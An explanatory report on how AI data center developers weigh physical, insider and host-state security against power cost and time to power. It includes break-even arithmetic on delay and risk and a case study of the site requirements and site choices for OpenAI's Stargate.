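# How security is weighed against cheap power and fast permitting when AI data center sites are chosen

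## What an AI site needs and what security means in choosing one

An AI data center is a building or campus of buildings filled with specialized chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. The largest new campuses, such as those that OpenAI and its partners are building under the name Stargate, need as much electricity as a city. Developers look for land where they can get that power cheaply and soon. Governments and security specialists also ask who could damage a site, steal from it or take control of it. A site with cheap, quickly available power can be a poor choice for security, and someone then has to decide which matters more. This section defines the terms needed to determine whether security has ever taken priority.

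### Power, permits and waiting

Electrical demand is measured in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. A campus that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that all the world's data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, an average draw of about 55 GW, and projected 950 TWh for 2030. Much of the growth comes from packing more chips into less space. The IEA expects that by 2027 a single server rack the size of a large refrigerator could have the same peak demand as 65 households.

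To take that much power from the grid, a developer needs interconnection, which means both approval to connect and the physical connection itself. The utility or regional grid operator studies whether its lines and power plants can carry the new load. If they cannot, somebody has to pay for upgrades and build them. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) includes grid connections, transformers, gas turbines and new transmission lines in a timeline of bottlenecks that runs to six years.

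US rules for connecting large loads to the grid are changing. On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, opened proceedings on how regional grid operators connect these loads, as the National Law Review reported in *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation, and Large Load* (2026). The law firm Linklaters noted that the orders cover only six grid regions and exclude utilities elsewhere. Two otherwise similar sites can therefore fall under different connection rules.

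Some developers avoid or shorten the wait by generating power at the data center, usually from gas. This is called on-site generation or "behind-the-meter" power. In PJM, the grid region that covers much of the mid-Atlantic, a data center that runs mostly on its own plant could also buy a less firm grid service and perhaps avoid costly network upgrades, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*.

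The grid is still the preferred power source for most data centers, and the time saved by on-site power is uncertain. The IEA calculated that a reliable on-site gas supply needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data center's demand. Turbines are also scarce, after orders rose 70% in 2025. The agency doubts that on-site plants are clearly faster at scale. Using satellite tracking, it found land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of the American projects.

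Permitting covers the other approvals a project needs, such as zoning, environmental review and air permits for turbines. Some U.S. counties already have moratoriums on new data centers in force, and statewide versions are advancing in some legislatures, according to the Brookings Institution paper *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). In *Data center site selection strategy update* (2026), the lawyer Julianne Prisco judged that legislation, regulation and community action now shape American site decisions as much as dedicated power does.

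Time to power is how long it takes to get usable electricity at the needed scale after choosing a site. Developers often care about it most, because idle chips lose value while competitors train. Long domestic waits are also the usual argument for building abroad. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) expected energy and permitting limits to push many AI data centers outside the West, where they would be more exposed to attack. That forecast may be too strong for the United States, which Brookings noted has one of the fastest times to power in the world despite its queues.

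### Training, inference and distance

AI data centers do two kinds of work. The first, training, produces a model by adjusting its weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished system, over weeks or months. No customer is waiting for a response, so a training campus can be thousands of kilometers from the nearest user. The distance between chips does matter, because they exchange results constantly during training. Developers therefore like to put very many of them in one place.

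Inference is the use of a trained model to answer requests. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so using a site 5,000 kilometers away adds a round-trip delay of about 50 milliseconds to the time the chips take to compute an answer. That delay is a nuisance in a live voice conversation but irrelevant to a research task that takes the model ten minutes. Some inference therefore has to run near users, while some can run wherever training does.

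Training can be placed anywhere, so a developer can build a training campus where power is cheapest or where the site would be safest, and users will not notice either way. But a safe training site protects only the copy of the weights kept there, and every site that runs the model needs its own copy. The American research organization RAND (2024) noted in its study of how to protect weights that if less secure copies exist elsewhere, a thief can take one of those, however well the original is protected.

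### Concerns that depend on place

Four security concerns depend on where a data center is built: physical attack, theft or espionage by people with access, control by the host state, and dependence on exposed power and fiber lines.

Physical attack is the most obvious security threat. Data centers are big and hard to hide, and losing cooling equipment, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. The likely attackers vary widely by location. Iranian drones damaged Amazon facilities in the Gulf in March 2026, while RAND cites a Chicago data facility where robbers overpowered a guard and stole servers in the fourth break-in there in two years. Developers can harden a site with reinforced construction, underground halls, drone jamming or air defense. Brookings warned that such measures are costly and may not hold against sustained attacks by swarms of cheap drones. If that is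 right, building far from a hostile state offers protection that hardening cannot fully replace.

The risk of theft and espionage by people with access depends on a site's location, which affects who its guards, technicians, cleaners and contractors are and who may be able to put pressure on them. RAND collected cases including attackers who posed as night janitors at a London bank to plant recording devices on its computers, and accusations that Russia recruited Ukrainian officers by threatening their families. It added that model weights will be significantly harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for such operations on their own soil. Thieves may also target the hardware, since standard data center chips such as Nvidia's H100 are small enough to smuggle.

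In a 2026 survey by AFCOM, an association of data center professionals, 61% of respondents ranked human threats among their top concerns, compared with 58% for ransomware. The human threats category includes outsiders as well as staff, so the result is only weak evidence of how much operators worry about insiders.

The host state is the country where a data center is located and whose laws govern it. Its authorities may be able to compel an operator to disclose data or alter operations, and even close allies' laws do not always match American interests. Once a company has invested billions in a campus it cannot move, the host government also gains political leverage over the company and perhaps over its home country. In the most extreme case, the state seizes the site. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers forced their way into data centers across the country and held employees at gunpoint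 if they resisted. Fences do not protect against any of these risks. Encryption with the keys held abroad gives partial protection, but it does not stop a government from shutting the site down.

The last concern is damage to the high-voltage lines, substations, gas pipelines and fiber cables outside the fence, which can extend for many kilometers over land that the developer neither owns nor guards. Such damage can stop work at the site even though nothing is stolen. If the site loses power, everything stops once the backup runs out. If it loses its fiber link, outside users lose access to inference, though a training run inside one campus could in principle continue. On-site generation makes the site less reliant on the transmission line but usually more reliant on a gas pipeline.

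Other protections can be used at any site. RAND's list includes strong encryption, software that lets researchers use the weights without being able to copy them, caps on how much data can leave the system, background checks, and a rule that two people must approve sensitive changes. These mostly address theft and do little against a missile or a seizure. Their timing matters more than the site's location, since IAPS found that security features are simpler and cheaper to build in from the start than to add later.

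Any company can vet its employees wherever it builds, but the quality of the vetting depends on local records, local law and who is available to hire. In guidance that has since been superseded, the Department of Defense (2013) warned that rooms for classified intelligence would cost significantly more to build overseas, mainly because of the security requirements for the people and companies designing and building them.

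### RAND's levels and the question of location

In 2024 RAND defined five security levels for protecting model weights, each based on the attackers it should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professionals making opportunistic attempts. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, and SL5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND offered the levels as benchmarks rather than a standard, and considered SL5 unachievable at the time.

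RAND names no country, region or type of site at any level. The closest it comes is an example at SL3, Amazon's GovCloud, a separate cloud for sensitive government work. The physical measures concern the building and its guards. At SL3, every path from public space to the machines must pass at least two locked entryways or staffed checkpoints, and guards must sweep the premises often, for instance hourly. At SL4, the machines that hold weights must not sit beside thin walls shared with an untrusted space. SL5 requires several armed guards at all times and protection equivalent to that for the most sensitive American intelligence. The levels cover only theft and copying. RAND left the availability of models outside its scope, so a data center within easy range of hostile drones could still satisfy SL5.

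A successor, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is a preliminary draft from a nonprofit task force. It states that layered physical security should inform site selection. It adopts alarm response times from the rules for classified facilities, which are five minutes where secret material lies open and fifteen where it is locked away. A site far from any police station would need its own responders to meet those times.

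The draft also requires each "weight enclave", the isolated system with direct access to protected weights, to stay within a single facility, and large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues conceded that training across distant sites may be infeasible under that rule. For site planners, the strictest protection against theft therefore discourages a defense against attack known as dispersal, which spreads capacity over several sites so that one strike cannot stop all of it.

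The rules for classified facilities, which both RAND and the task force drew on, vary by location. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) has separate chapters for facilities inside and outside the United States, and bases construction criteria abroad on threat ratings.

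By mid-2026, the US government had published nothing comparable for AI data centers. A July draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), covers the computing environment but leaves the site perimeter, buildings, power and cooling controls, supply chain and personnel to a separate effort. More guidance is coming. The agenda of a workshop that NIST (2026) held that month listed talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft and a government framework for AI data center security.

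### What counts as a security-driven change

No rule tells developers where to build, so the influence of security has to be judged from what happened to particular projects. A security-driven change is a documented case of a project being stopped, moved, dispersed, hardened, delayed, or given a new owner or tenant for a security reason.

A security measure counts here only if it changed an earlier plan. Air defenses that an operator adds after an attack count. Fences and cameras in the original design do not, because nearly every data center has them. A security condition, which is a protective duty that a government attaches to land, a permit, an investment approval or a chip license, counts only if the project changed to meet it.

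Evidence for such a change comes in three grades:

- An official order or a company statement that gives security as the reason. This is the best evidence that a change happened. It can still mislead about motive, since a company short of money may prefer to talk about security.
- A press report that relies on sources, named or unnamed. Its weight depends on how close the sources were to the decision and whether other outlets confirmed the story.
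- An inference from timing and circumstances, where nobody involved has given a reason. A project that stalls the month after an attack nearby may have stalled over financing.

A security benefit that a developer advertises after choosing a site does not show that security affected the choice. For example, a company might buy a remote tract because it has a gas pipeline and a willing county, then mention at the opening that the tract is also far from crowds and easy to patrol. Even if this is true, it gives no reason to think that the company would have bought different land if security had not mattered.

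Evidence from before the purchase is much more useful, which is one reason it matters when security staff join the process. The Security Industry Association (2026), a trade group, recommends that they take part before anyone buys land or signs a lease, and that they weigh threat exposure, present and future neighbors, and jurisdiction. Its recommendation does not show how often developers do this. The AFCOM survey found that 84% of respondents had changed their physical security requirements in the previous 12 to 24 months, which suggests concern about security but does not link that concern to the choice of any site.

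The test will miss some cases. When a company privately rules out a country on its security team's advice, there is no order or announcement, and often no leak. The number of confirmed changes is therefore a minimum, and the undercount is probably worst at the earliest stage of site selection, when a company loses least by ruling out a place.

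## What delay, electricity and protection cost

A safer site may have more expensive electricity, a longer wait for power or higher construction costs. These costs differ greatly for a 1 GW campus, where one month of delay can cost more than several years of higher electricity prices.

### One gigawatt, one month

A campus that draws a constant 1 GW uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year, so a site where power is $10 per MWh cheaper saves $87.6 million a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI infrastructure, used an average American price of $83.40 per MWh in its cost model of a typical large site, so a $10 discount would be about 12%.

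A campus that is finished and full of chips but has no electricity still loses value. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, put the cost of the first 1 GW phase of Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi at $30 billion. An owner that writes off $30 billion evenly over five years loses $500 million of value a month. Earning back one idle month from the $10 discount would take 5.7 years, by which time the equipment would be fully written off.

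Assuming full load overstates the value of the discount. Epoch AI assumed that data centers use 71% of their capacity on average. At that level of use, the discount saves about $62 million a year, and one idle month costs as much as the discount saves in eight years.

The $30 billion figure is also low by current American standards. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimated about $41 billion for 1 GW. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, expects 1 GW with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysis based on company filings, quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as putting the figure at about $50 billion.

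The cost of delay depends as much on how long the chips stay useful as on their price. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumed a useful life of three years, on the grounds that data center chips often last no longer. Epoch AI tested lifetimes of three and seven years. The table shows how much value an idle campus loses each month under these assumptions.

| Cost of 1 GW | Written off over 3 years | Over 5 years | Over 7 years |
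|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion (Stargate UAE, first phase) | $833 million | $500 million | $357 million |
| $41 billion (Van Nieuwerburgh) | $1,139 million | $683 million | $488 million |
| $50 billion (Huang) | $1,389 million | $833 million | $595 million |

Even the smallest figure equals about four years of the $10 discount. The largest equals almost 16.

The table depreciates buildings as quickly as chips, which overstates the loss. Scaled up to 1 GW, Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate is $28 billion for computing equipment and $13 billion for buildings and power infrastructure. If the equipment lasts five years and the rest twenty, an idle month costs $467 million for the equipment and $54 million for everything else. The total of $521 million is close to the original $500 million.

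Depreciation also leaves out the cost of the capital tied up in the equipment. Epoch AI includes that cost and estimates that owning and running 1 GW of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year, or about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. On its assumptions, electricity accounts for only about $0.6 billion of the $8.5 billion. The rest is roughly $660 million a month, most of which the owner pays even when the site isn't operating. Foxconn expects a power bill of $1.3 billion a year and hardware depreciation of about six times that, which comes to a similar $650 million a month.

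### What the month could have earned

Lost revenue is another way to price a delay, and it varies much more. Huang used $40 billion a year as the revenue from 1 GW, or $3.3 billion a month. Cape Fear Advisors found that this matches the price that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed for three- to six-month contracts. Customers that commit for five years pay far less, between $9.7 million and $18.7 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment. For 1 GW of equipment, that is $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion a month.

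The lowest of those prices comes from Microsoft's contract with the data center company IREN. It is about $6.1 million a year per megawatt of total site power, including cooling, or roughly $510 million a month for 1 GW. At that price, monthly revenue barely covers the monthly write-off.

The two measures should not be added, because revenue pays for the write-off. A delay also does not always destroy revenue. A five-year contract that starts six months late may still run for five years, although the chips will be older throughout.

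The AI company waiting to move in may lose more than the owner, because it has to rent a substitute at short notice. Short-term prices exceed five-year prices by $21 million to $30 million per megawatt-year, which for 1 GW would be about $1.8 billion to $2.5 billion a month. This range is rough because, as Cape Fear Advisors cautioned, the contracts involve different chips, dates and ways of counting megawatts.

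Anthropic's spending shows that delay has a real cost. Its amended share prospectus put short-term computing, which it buys when demand exceeds its long-term capacity, at $5.0 billion for one quarter, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The company is also pressing its partners to finish $530 billion worth of leased data centers sooner. The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* attributes this to the profit each server could make by starting early.

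These sums explain why developers pay for speed. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* cited an Epoch AI estimate of $3.5 billion for a gas plant able to run 1 GW. If each month of delay costs $500 million, the plant pays for itself when it lets the data center open seven months sooner, even if the owner never uses it again. This older estimate may be low now that turbines are scarce. If it left out the IEA's 30% to 70% margin of extra capacity, the break-even would be nine to twelve months. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) identified on-site gas at at least three of the seven American Stargate sites, and judged that it would probably save time and raise costs.

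### When the chips can work somewhere else

The estimate of $500 million lost per month assumes that the chips sit unused. If the owner can install them at another site until the power arrives, only the buildings and power equipment are idle. On Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, the monthly loss before financing costs then falls from $521 million to $54 million, or to about $290 million if only half the chips can be installed elsewhere. Including financing costs at Epoch AI's rate for facilities raises the $54 million to about $140 million.

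A developer that learns of the delay early enough can do better still by postponing the chip order and perhaps the building too. It loses the profit it would have made in those months, but it has no idle machines, and the chips it eventually buys may be better. Delay is expensive mainly when it comes unexpectedly after the chips have been delivered.

Chips can move only if someone has spare powered space, which the industry lacks. It is easier to redirect them while a deployment is still being planned. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI dropped a planned expansion at Abilene, Texas, and directed that capacity to other locations. Microsoft then took up the adjacent 900 MW site.

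### The break-even rule

A safer site is worth choosing when

**reduction in the probability of loss × size of the loss > extra cost of power + delay + construction**

Suppose the safer site opens six months later. At $500 million a month, the delay costs $3 billion. If the danger is the complete loss of a $30 billion campus, the safer site has to cut the chance of that loss over the campus's lifetime by at least 10 percentage points to justify the wait. If the chance is only 5% at the faster site, even eliminating it would not be enough. Spread over five years, 10 points corresponds to an attack risk of about 2% a year.

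The price of the campus doesn't affect the threshold, because the cost of delay and the size of the loss are both proportional to it. Six months is 10% of a five-year chip life, so the threshold is 10 points whether the campus costs $30 billion or $50 billion. It rises to 17 points if the chips last three years and falls to 7 if they last seven.

A safer site is much easier to justify if it costs more but doesn't open later. An extra $10 per MWh for five years costs $438 million, which a 1.5-point reduction in risk would justify. A delay is also much easier to justify if the chips can work elsewhere in the meantime, because six months of idle buildings cost about $325 million, or 0.8% of a $41 billion campus.

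The worked case probably overstates the loss. An attack could come at any time, so on average the equipment would already be half written off. That cuts the loss to about $15 billion and doubles the threshold for a six-month delay to 20 points. Many attacks would also destroy only part of a campus. If the typical loss is a tenth of the site, or $3 billion, even complete safety would only just cover the cost of the delay.

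However, a ruined campus takes years to replace, and its customers would have to go elsewhere in the meantime. If the lost business were worth another $30 billion, the threshold would fall to 5 points. We can't tell from the rule which of these adjustments is largest. Under the rule, a developer would need to believe the risk is substantial before accepting a long delay, but a modest risk is enough to justify paying more for power.

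### The price of hardening and war insurance

Hardening can reduce the risk at a fast site without moving the campus. In expected value, $300 million of protection for a $30 billion campus covers its cost if it cuts the lifetime chance of losing the campus by one percentage point. Firm prices for hardening are scarce. Emirati officials are considering ways to harden their AI campus, but Reuters could not determine how much the changes would affect its cost or schedule.

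If hardening added, say, 10% to the $13 billion cost of buildings and power infrastructure at an American campus, it would cost $1.3 billion, as much as two and a half months of delay. To pay for itself, it would have to cut the chance of losing the whole $41 billion by about 3 percentage points. Hardening can therefore cost less than waiting for a safer site, provided that it works and does not delay construction.

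Ordinary commercial policies exclude armed conflict, so owners buy separate war insurance, which has published prices. Hoffman (2026), in *The cost of 'war insurance' in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*, reported figures from Joe Peiser, an executive at the insurance broker Aon. The annual price of $100 million of cover against war and terrorism in the Middle East rose from $250,000 before the Iran war to $5 million by April 2026. Another estimate from that month, in Business Insurance's *Middle East firms rush for war cover* (2026), was higher, at 6% to 8% of property value for real estate in the Gulf, up from well below 1% in peacetime.

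At Aon's rates, the annual premium on a $30 billion campus rises from $75 million before the war to $1.5 billion during it. The prewar premium was slightly less than a discount of $10 per MWh on power would save. The wartime premium equals $171 per MWh, which is about twice the average American price of electricity and more than a campus in the Gulf could plausibly save on power.

If the 5% annual premium equaled the annual chance of loss, the chance of loss over five years would be 23%, compared with 1.2% at the old rate. That difference would justify a delay of about 13 months to reach a site with prewar risk, or about seven months if the loss shrinks as the equipment ages. But premiums also include a margin for profit and uncertainty, and insurers charged these rates in the middle of a war. The first $100 million of cover is also the part most likely to pay out, since even minor damage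 would draw on it, so the fair rate for a whole campus would be lower.

An owner could not have bought that much coverage anyway. Peiser said that before the war, developers could get up to $3 billion of coverage for a single property. By April, Aon could probably arrange at most $100 million, a third of 1% of the value of a $30 billion campus.

Insurance falls short in peaceful countries too. S&P Global Ratings' *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* puts total insurable values at $20 billion to $30 billion per location, while some large insurers now offer coverage limits in the low single-digit billions. Several insurers can share one site, but S&P still expects owners to carry much of the risk of interrupted business and lost computing equipment, often through insurance companies they own. A developer would therefore bear much of the financial loss from a physical attack,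 and has good reason to consider that risk when choosing a site.

### What cross-border siting saves

*Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) used a model to estimate the savings from building data centers in countries where energy is plentiful and sending computing work there over fiber.

The researchers first calculated construction costs in more than 4,000 regions, using local conditions for energy, water, fiber and land. For each region, they estimated one price for a data center on the grid and another for one with its own generation. They excluded places where capital would cost more than the expected return. They then used an optimization model covering 149 countries to place the new data centers the world would need by 2030 at the lowest total cost, including a penalty for capacity left unconnected.

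Qu and colleagues ran 36 scenarios, combining four paths for data center growth with nine for climate policy. The model kept 5% of the computing work local and let a quarter of the work on AI-type servers move anywhere. Most of the rest could move only within a 100-millisecond limit on response time.

If countries relied on expanding their own energy systems, 10% to 15% of the world's data center capacity would still face connection delays in 2030. Moving the work to other countries could bring more than 95% of that delayed capacity online. Nearly 90% of the relocated capacity would come from the United States and Europe, and the preferred destinations would be Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula. Construction costs would fall by 43.7% to 46.7%, and energy costs by 17.3% to 20.4%.

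The construction saving is relative to data centers at home that generate their own power, so a developer with a prompt grid connection would save much less. It also excludes the chips. In the slow-growth scenario, facility costs fell from $17.7 to $9.6 per watt of computing capacity, a saving of 46%, or $8.1 billion for 1 GW. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the computing hardware for 1 GW of servers at $30 billion. Including that hardware reduces the saving to about 17%.

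At Epoch AI's average American price, the energy saving would be worth roughly $126 million to $149 million a year at full load, only about the cost of eight or nine idle days. The relief from connection delays is probably more valuable, but the model cannot be used to estimate its value per month because it represents 2030 as a single year.

Qu and colleagues acknowledged that they did not explicitly model energy security or data security. Their model includes country risk through the cost of capital, which may capture some political danger, but it does not represent drone strikes, spies on the staff or governments that demand access. The omission could change the ranking of destinations. A war premium of 5% a year on the remaining $39.6 billion would use up the $8.1 billion construction saving in about four years. Such a premium would be a serious objection to a site on the Arabian Peninsula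 but irrelevant to one in Canada.

### Theft, and harm that falls on others

The result of the break-even rule depends on whose losses are counted. When a missile hits a campus, the owner loses the campus. When a thief copies the model weights, the machines keep running and the developer still has its model, though it may lose some of its customers, reputation and lead over competitors. If the thief uses the model for cyberattacks or weapons development, most of the harm falls on people who had no say in where the data center was built.

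A developer that counts only its own losses may choose a site that leaves others worse off. Suppose, hypothetically, that a more secure site costs an extra $500 million and cuts the chance of theft by 5 percentage points. If a theft would cost the developer $2 billion, the extra security is worth $100 million to it, so it will choose the cheaper site. If the theft would also do $50 billion of harm to others, the extra security is worth $2.6 billion in total, but the developer still has no financial reason to pay for it.

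Separate ownership weakens the incentive further. Van Nieuwerburgh described how leases, joint ventures and investment funds increasingly separate the companies that use the computing from those that own the buildings. A landlord loses little from stolen model weights as long as its tenant keeps paying rent. The tenant can demand better protection in the lease, but it has no financial reason to spend more on it than its own share of the loss.

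Developers have their own reasons to protect model weights. A leading model may be worth many billions to its developer, which could lose government contracts as well as its technical lead if the weights were stolen. But developers have no commercial reason to spend as much on security as the total harm from a theft would justify, particularly if doing so delays a data center's opening by months.

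Legal liability could narrow the gap. If a developer had to compensate people harmed by the theft of its model, it would count their losses when choosing a site, and in the example above it would choose the secure one. But victims would have to trace the harm to the stolen copy, and a court might put most of the blame on the thief. The damages could also exceed everything the developer owns. Bankruptcy would then limit what it pays, so the threat of liability would have less effect on its choice of site.

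Compulsory insurance would help with the last problem, because an insurer would pay claims that the developer could not. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect sites and charge more for weak ones. Insurers already give some weight to how well a company manages its risks. The law firm McGuireWoods advised in *When Geopolitics Disrupts the Cloud* that operators that can show sound AI risk assessment and vendor checks are better placed to negotiate favorable terms.

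Insurance against the theft of model weights would be difficult to price. S&P describes the loss records for large data centers as limited, and those records cover familiar events such as property damage and business interruption. An insurer would have to estimate how likely a theft is at a particular site and how much damage someone could do with the stolen model. It would probably cap its payments well below the worst case, so the developer's calculations would still leave out the largest harms.

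## How developers choose: Stargate and other large US campuses

On January 30, 2025, OpenAI published its *Request for Proposals (RFP) for Large AI Data Center Projects*. It sought land and power for Stargate, the program OpenAI had announced that month with the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Companies rarely publish what they look for in a site, so the request is a useful record of what a developer in a hurry wanted to know and which information it wanted first.

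### What OpenAI asked bidders

Every bid had to open with a summary of at most one page, giving:

- the location
- the total acreage
- the maximum power
- the power available in the first quarter of 2027
- the power available in the first quarter of 2028
- the computing load the site could support in the first quarter of 2028
- examples of earlier projects, if the bidder had any

Four of the seven items concern how much electricity the site would have and when, so a reader could rank the bids by power and date from the summaries alone. The dates were demanding, with the first about two years after OpenAI published the request and the second about three. The large AI sites that Epoch AI has tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 GW. A bidder that still had to join a long interconnection queue would have had little power to list for 2027.

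The full proposal covered the same subjects in more detail. On location, OpenAI asked about nearby power and water, room for the grid supply to grow, features such as wetlands and hills, access for construction traffic, and support from the community and local government. Bidders had to provide a schedule for the power supply and evidence of a partnership with a utility. OpenAI preferred proposals that already had a preliminary site design, a list of vendors and a dated timeline for handing over each data hall.

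It said that it would judge the proposals on four criteria:

- **Technical feasibility:** whether the site could meet the technical requirements and get to market fast enough.
- **Commercial viability:** a sound financial model and good use of incentives.
- **Risk mitigation:** plans for regulatory, construction, environmental, supply-chain and workforce risks.
- **Community and economic benefits:** jobs and local development.

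OpenAI did not publish how it weighted its criteria, so outsiders can't tell how much cheaper power had to be to make up for a later date. The criteria do show what it meant by risk, such as a county refusing an air permit, transformers arriving late, or a shortage of electricians. All five categories cover problems that could delay the project or raise its cost without anyone intending harm.

OpenAI's request does not contain the word "security." OpenAI did not ask how far the site was from a chemical plant or an airport, who owned the neighboring land, how quickly police could arrive, or how exposed the substation was. It asked for cost estimates covering land, power infrastructure, foundations and building shells, mechanical and electrical equipment, and engineering. The estimates have no line for physical protection, although guards could come under staffing.

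A few items would help against an attack anyway. Bidders had to describe redundant power paths, backup systems, fuel storage, and protection against flood and fire. They also had to coordinate with at least two major fiber suppliers. A second fiber route is useful whether the first is cut by accident or sabotage. But redundancy works best against independent failures. If each of two routes has a 1% chance of being down on a given day, and the failures are independent, both will be down on one day in 10,000 on average. An attacker who knows where both run can cut them on the same night, and two suppliers may even have cables in the same trench.

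Two other parts of the request relate indirectly to security. OpenAI wanted sites only in the United States, which removes the risk of interference by a foreign host state. It gave no reason for the restriction, and Stargate was an American investment program from the start. Bidders also had to say who would own the land, the buildings, the computers, the power plant and the substation. The answers could have revealed a worrying foreign owner, but OpenAI asked for them as part of the business model.

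### Whether the security terms are somewhere else

OpenAI may have had good reasons not to publish its security requirements. The request was open to anyone, and a list of the hazards that worry OpenAI would help an attacker. OpenAI also told bidders that further technical requirements would follow during the process. Those could have included a confidential security rule, which could have affected the scoring because technical feasibility was one of the criteria. And many protections, such as locked entryways and staff vetting, depend on how the building is designed and run, so OpenAI would not have needed to raise them with someone offering land and a grid connection.

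This is plausible, and probably right for design requirements, but the timeline makes it less convincing for the choice of site. OpenAI planned to draw up its shortlist on March 21, 2025, only 11 days after the later of the two submission deadlines in the document. If 300 proposals had arrived by then, its staff would have had to review about 27 a day, including weekends, and could hardly have carried out a threat assessment for each. They could have assessed a shortlist, and they had more time for this than planned, since OpenAI meant to select sites on April 11 but did not announce any until September.

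A security check at that stage can only reject sites that have already passed the comparison on power. Suppose a company cuts 300 bids to 20 by comparing power and dates, and its security team then rejects the two least secure. The safest of the 300 may have ranked 40th on power and been cut before the security team saw it. A confidential review like this would still influence the choice, but much less than a security criterion in the first round.

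OpenAI's public statements about the selection give little support to the argument that it used hidden security criteria. Neither the request nor the September announcement by OpenAI (2025) mentions confidential security terms. The closest remark in the announcement is from Clay Magouyrk, Oracle's chief executive, who calls the company's AI infrastructure "reliable, scalable, and secure", but this describes a cloud service rather than a site. The argument therefore rests on how a careful company would be expected to act.

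### From 300 proposals to the Stargate sites

OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank reviewed more than 300 proposals from over 30 states, according to OpenAI. On September 23, 2025, they announced five new sites: Shackelford County and Milam County in Texas, Doña Ana County in New Mexico, Lordstown in Ohio, and a Midwestern site later identified as Port Washington, Wisconsin. The flagship campus in Abilene, Texas, was already running, and a seventh site, in Saline Township, Michigan, came later.

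The companies called the selection process rigorous, but their announcement gave few reasons for the results and did not explain why one county was chosen over another. They said that the Milam County and Lordstown sites would allow faster deployment, greater scalability and better cost efficiency. They also said that the three Oracle sites and an expansion at Abilene could together deliver more than 5.5 GW of capacity, and they expected the sites to create over 25,000 on-site jobs. Axios' *OpenAI announces five new sites for Stargate data center project* (2025) noted that two Texas Republicans, Senator Ted Cruz and Representative Jodey Arrington, joined the companies for the event in Abilene, so there was visible local political support.

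The table shows Abilene and the four new sites that OpenAI named that day. Capacities are Epoch AI's estimates of total site power, including cooling.

| Site | Developer | Planned capacity | Main power source | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | 1.2 GW | Grid, plus on-site gas | All eight buildings probably running by November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | 2.0 GW | On-site gas | Under construction, first building likely in August 2027 |
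| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | 2.2 GW | On-site gas | Under construction, power supply in dispute |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | 1.2 GW | Mostly new on-site generation and storage | Under construction, completion likely at the end of 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | Under 0.3 GW | Probably the grid | Some land cleared by April 2026, no completion date |

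Abilene had a head start on power. Its developers first planned the site for cryptocurrency mining and changed course after ChatGPT set off the AI boom, according to O'Brien (2026) in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want*. The site had a 200 MW substation by 2022. In *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, Epoch AI judged that this substation, after an expansion in 2024, was enough for the first two buildings. The first building was running about 16 months after land clearing began, while work continued on a second substation of 1 GW. Oracle told investors in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. The campus draws mainly on the regional grid, which nearby wind farms help supply, and Oracle has described the campus's 350 MW gas plant as backup.

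Abilene had a large tract with a working substation and room for more power. Few other places had such a site, and the 2025 request later called for the same features, but this does not prove why OpenAI and Oracle chose Abilene.

The next Stargate site, in Shackelford County, is 20 km from the Abilene campus, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*. Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture* described a $25 billion project of ten data centers on 1,200 acres, which Vantage had announced in August 2025, a month before OpenAI named the site. OpenAI therefore chose a project that already had a developer, a design and a construction schedule.

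Epoch AI estimates that the two campuses will eventually hold $84 billion worth of buildings and equipment within 20 km of each other. A company that wanted to spread out its capacity to protect it from attack or disaster would probably have put its second campus farther from the first. Shackelford will run on its own gas plant, so a grid failure would not necessarily stop both campuses. But the same storm could hit both, and they may share some gas and fiber routes.

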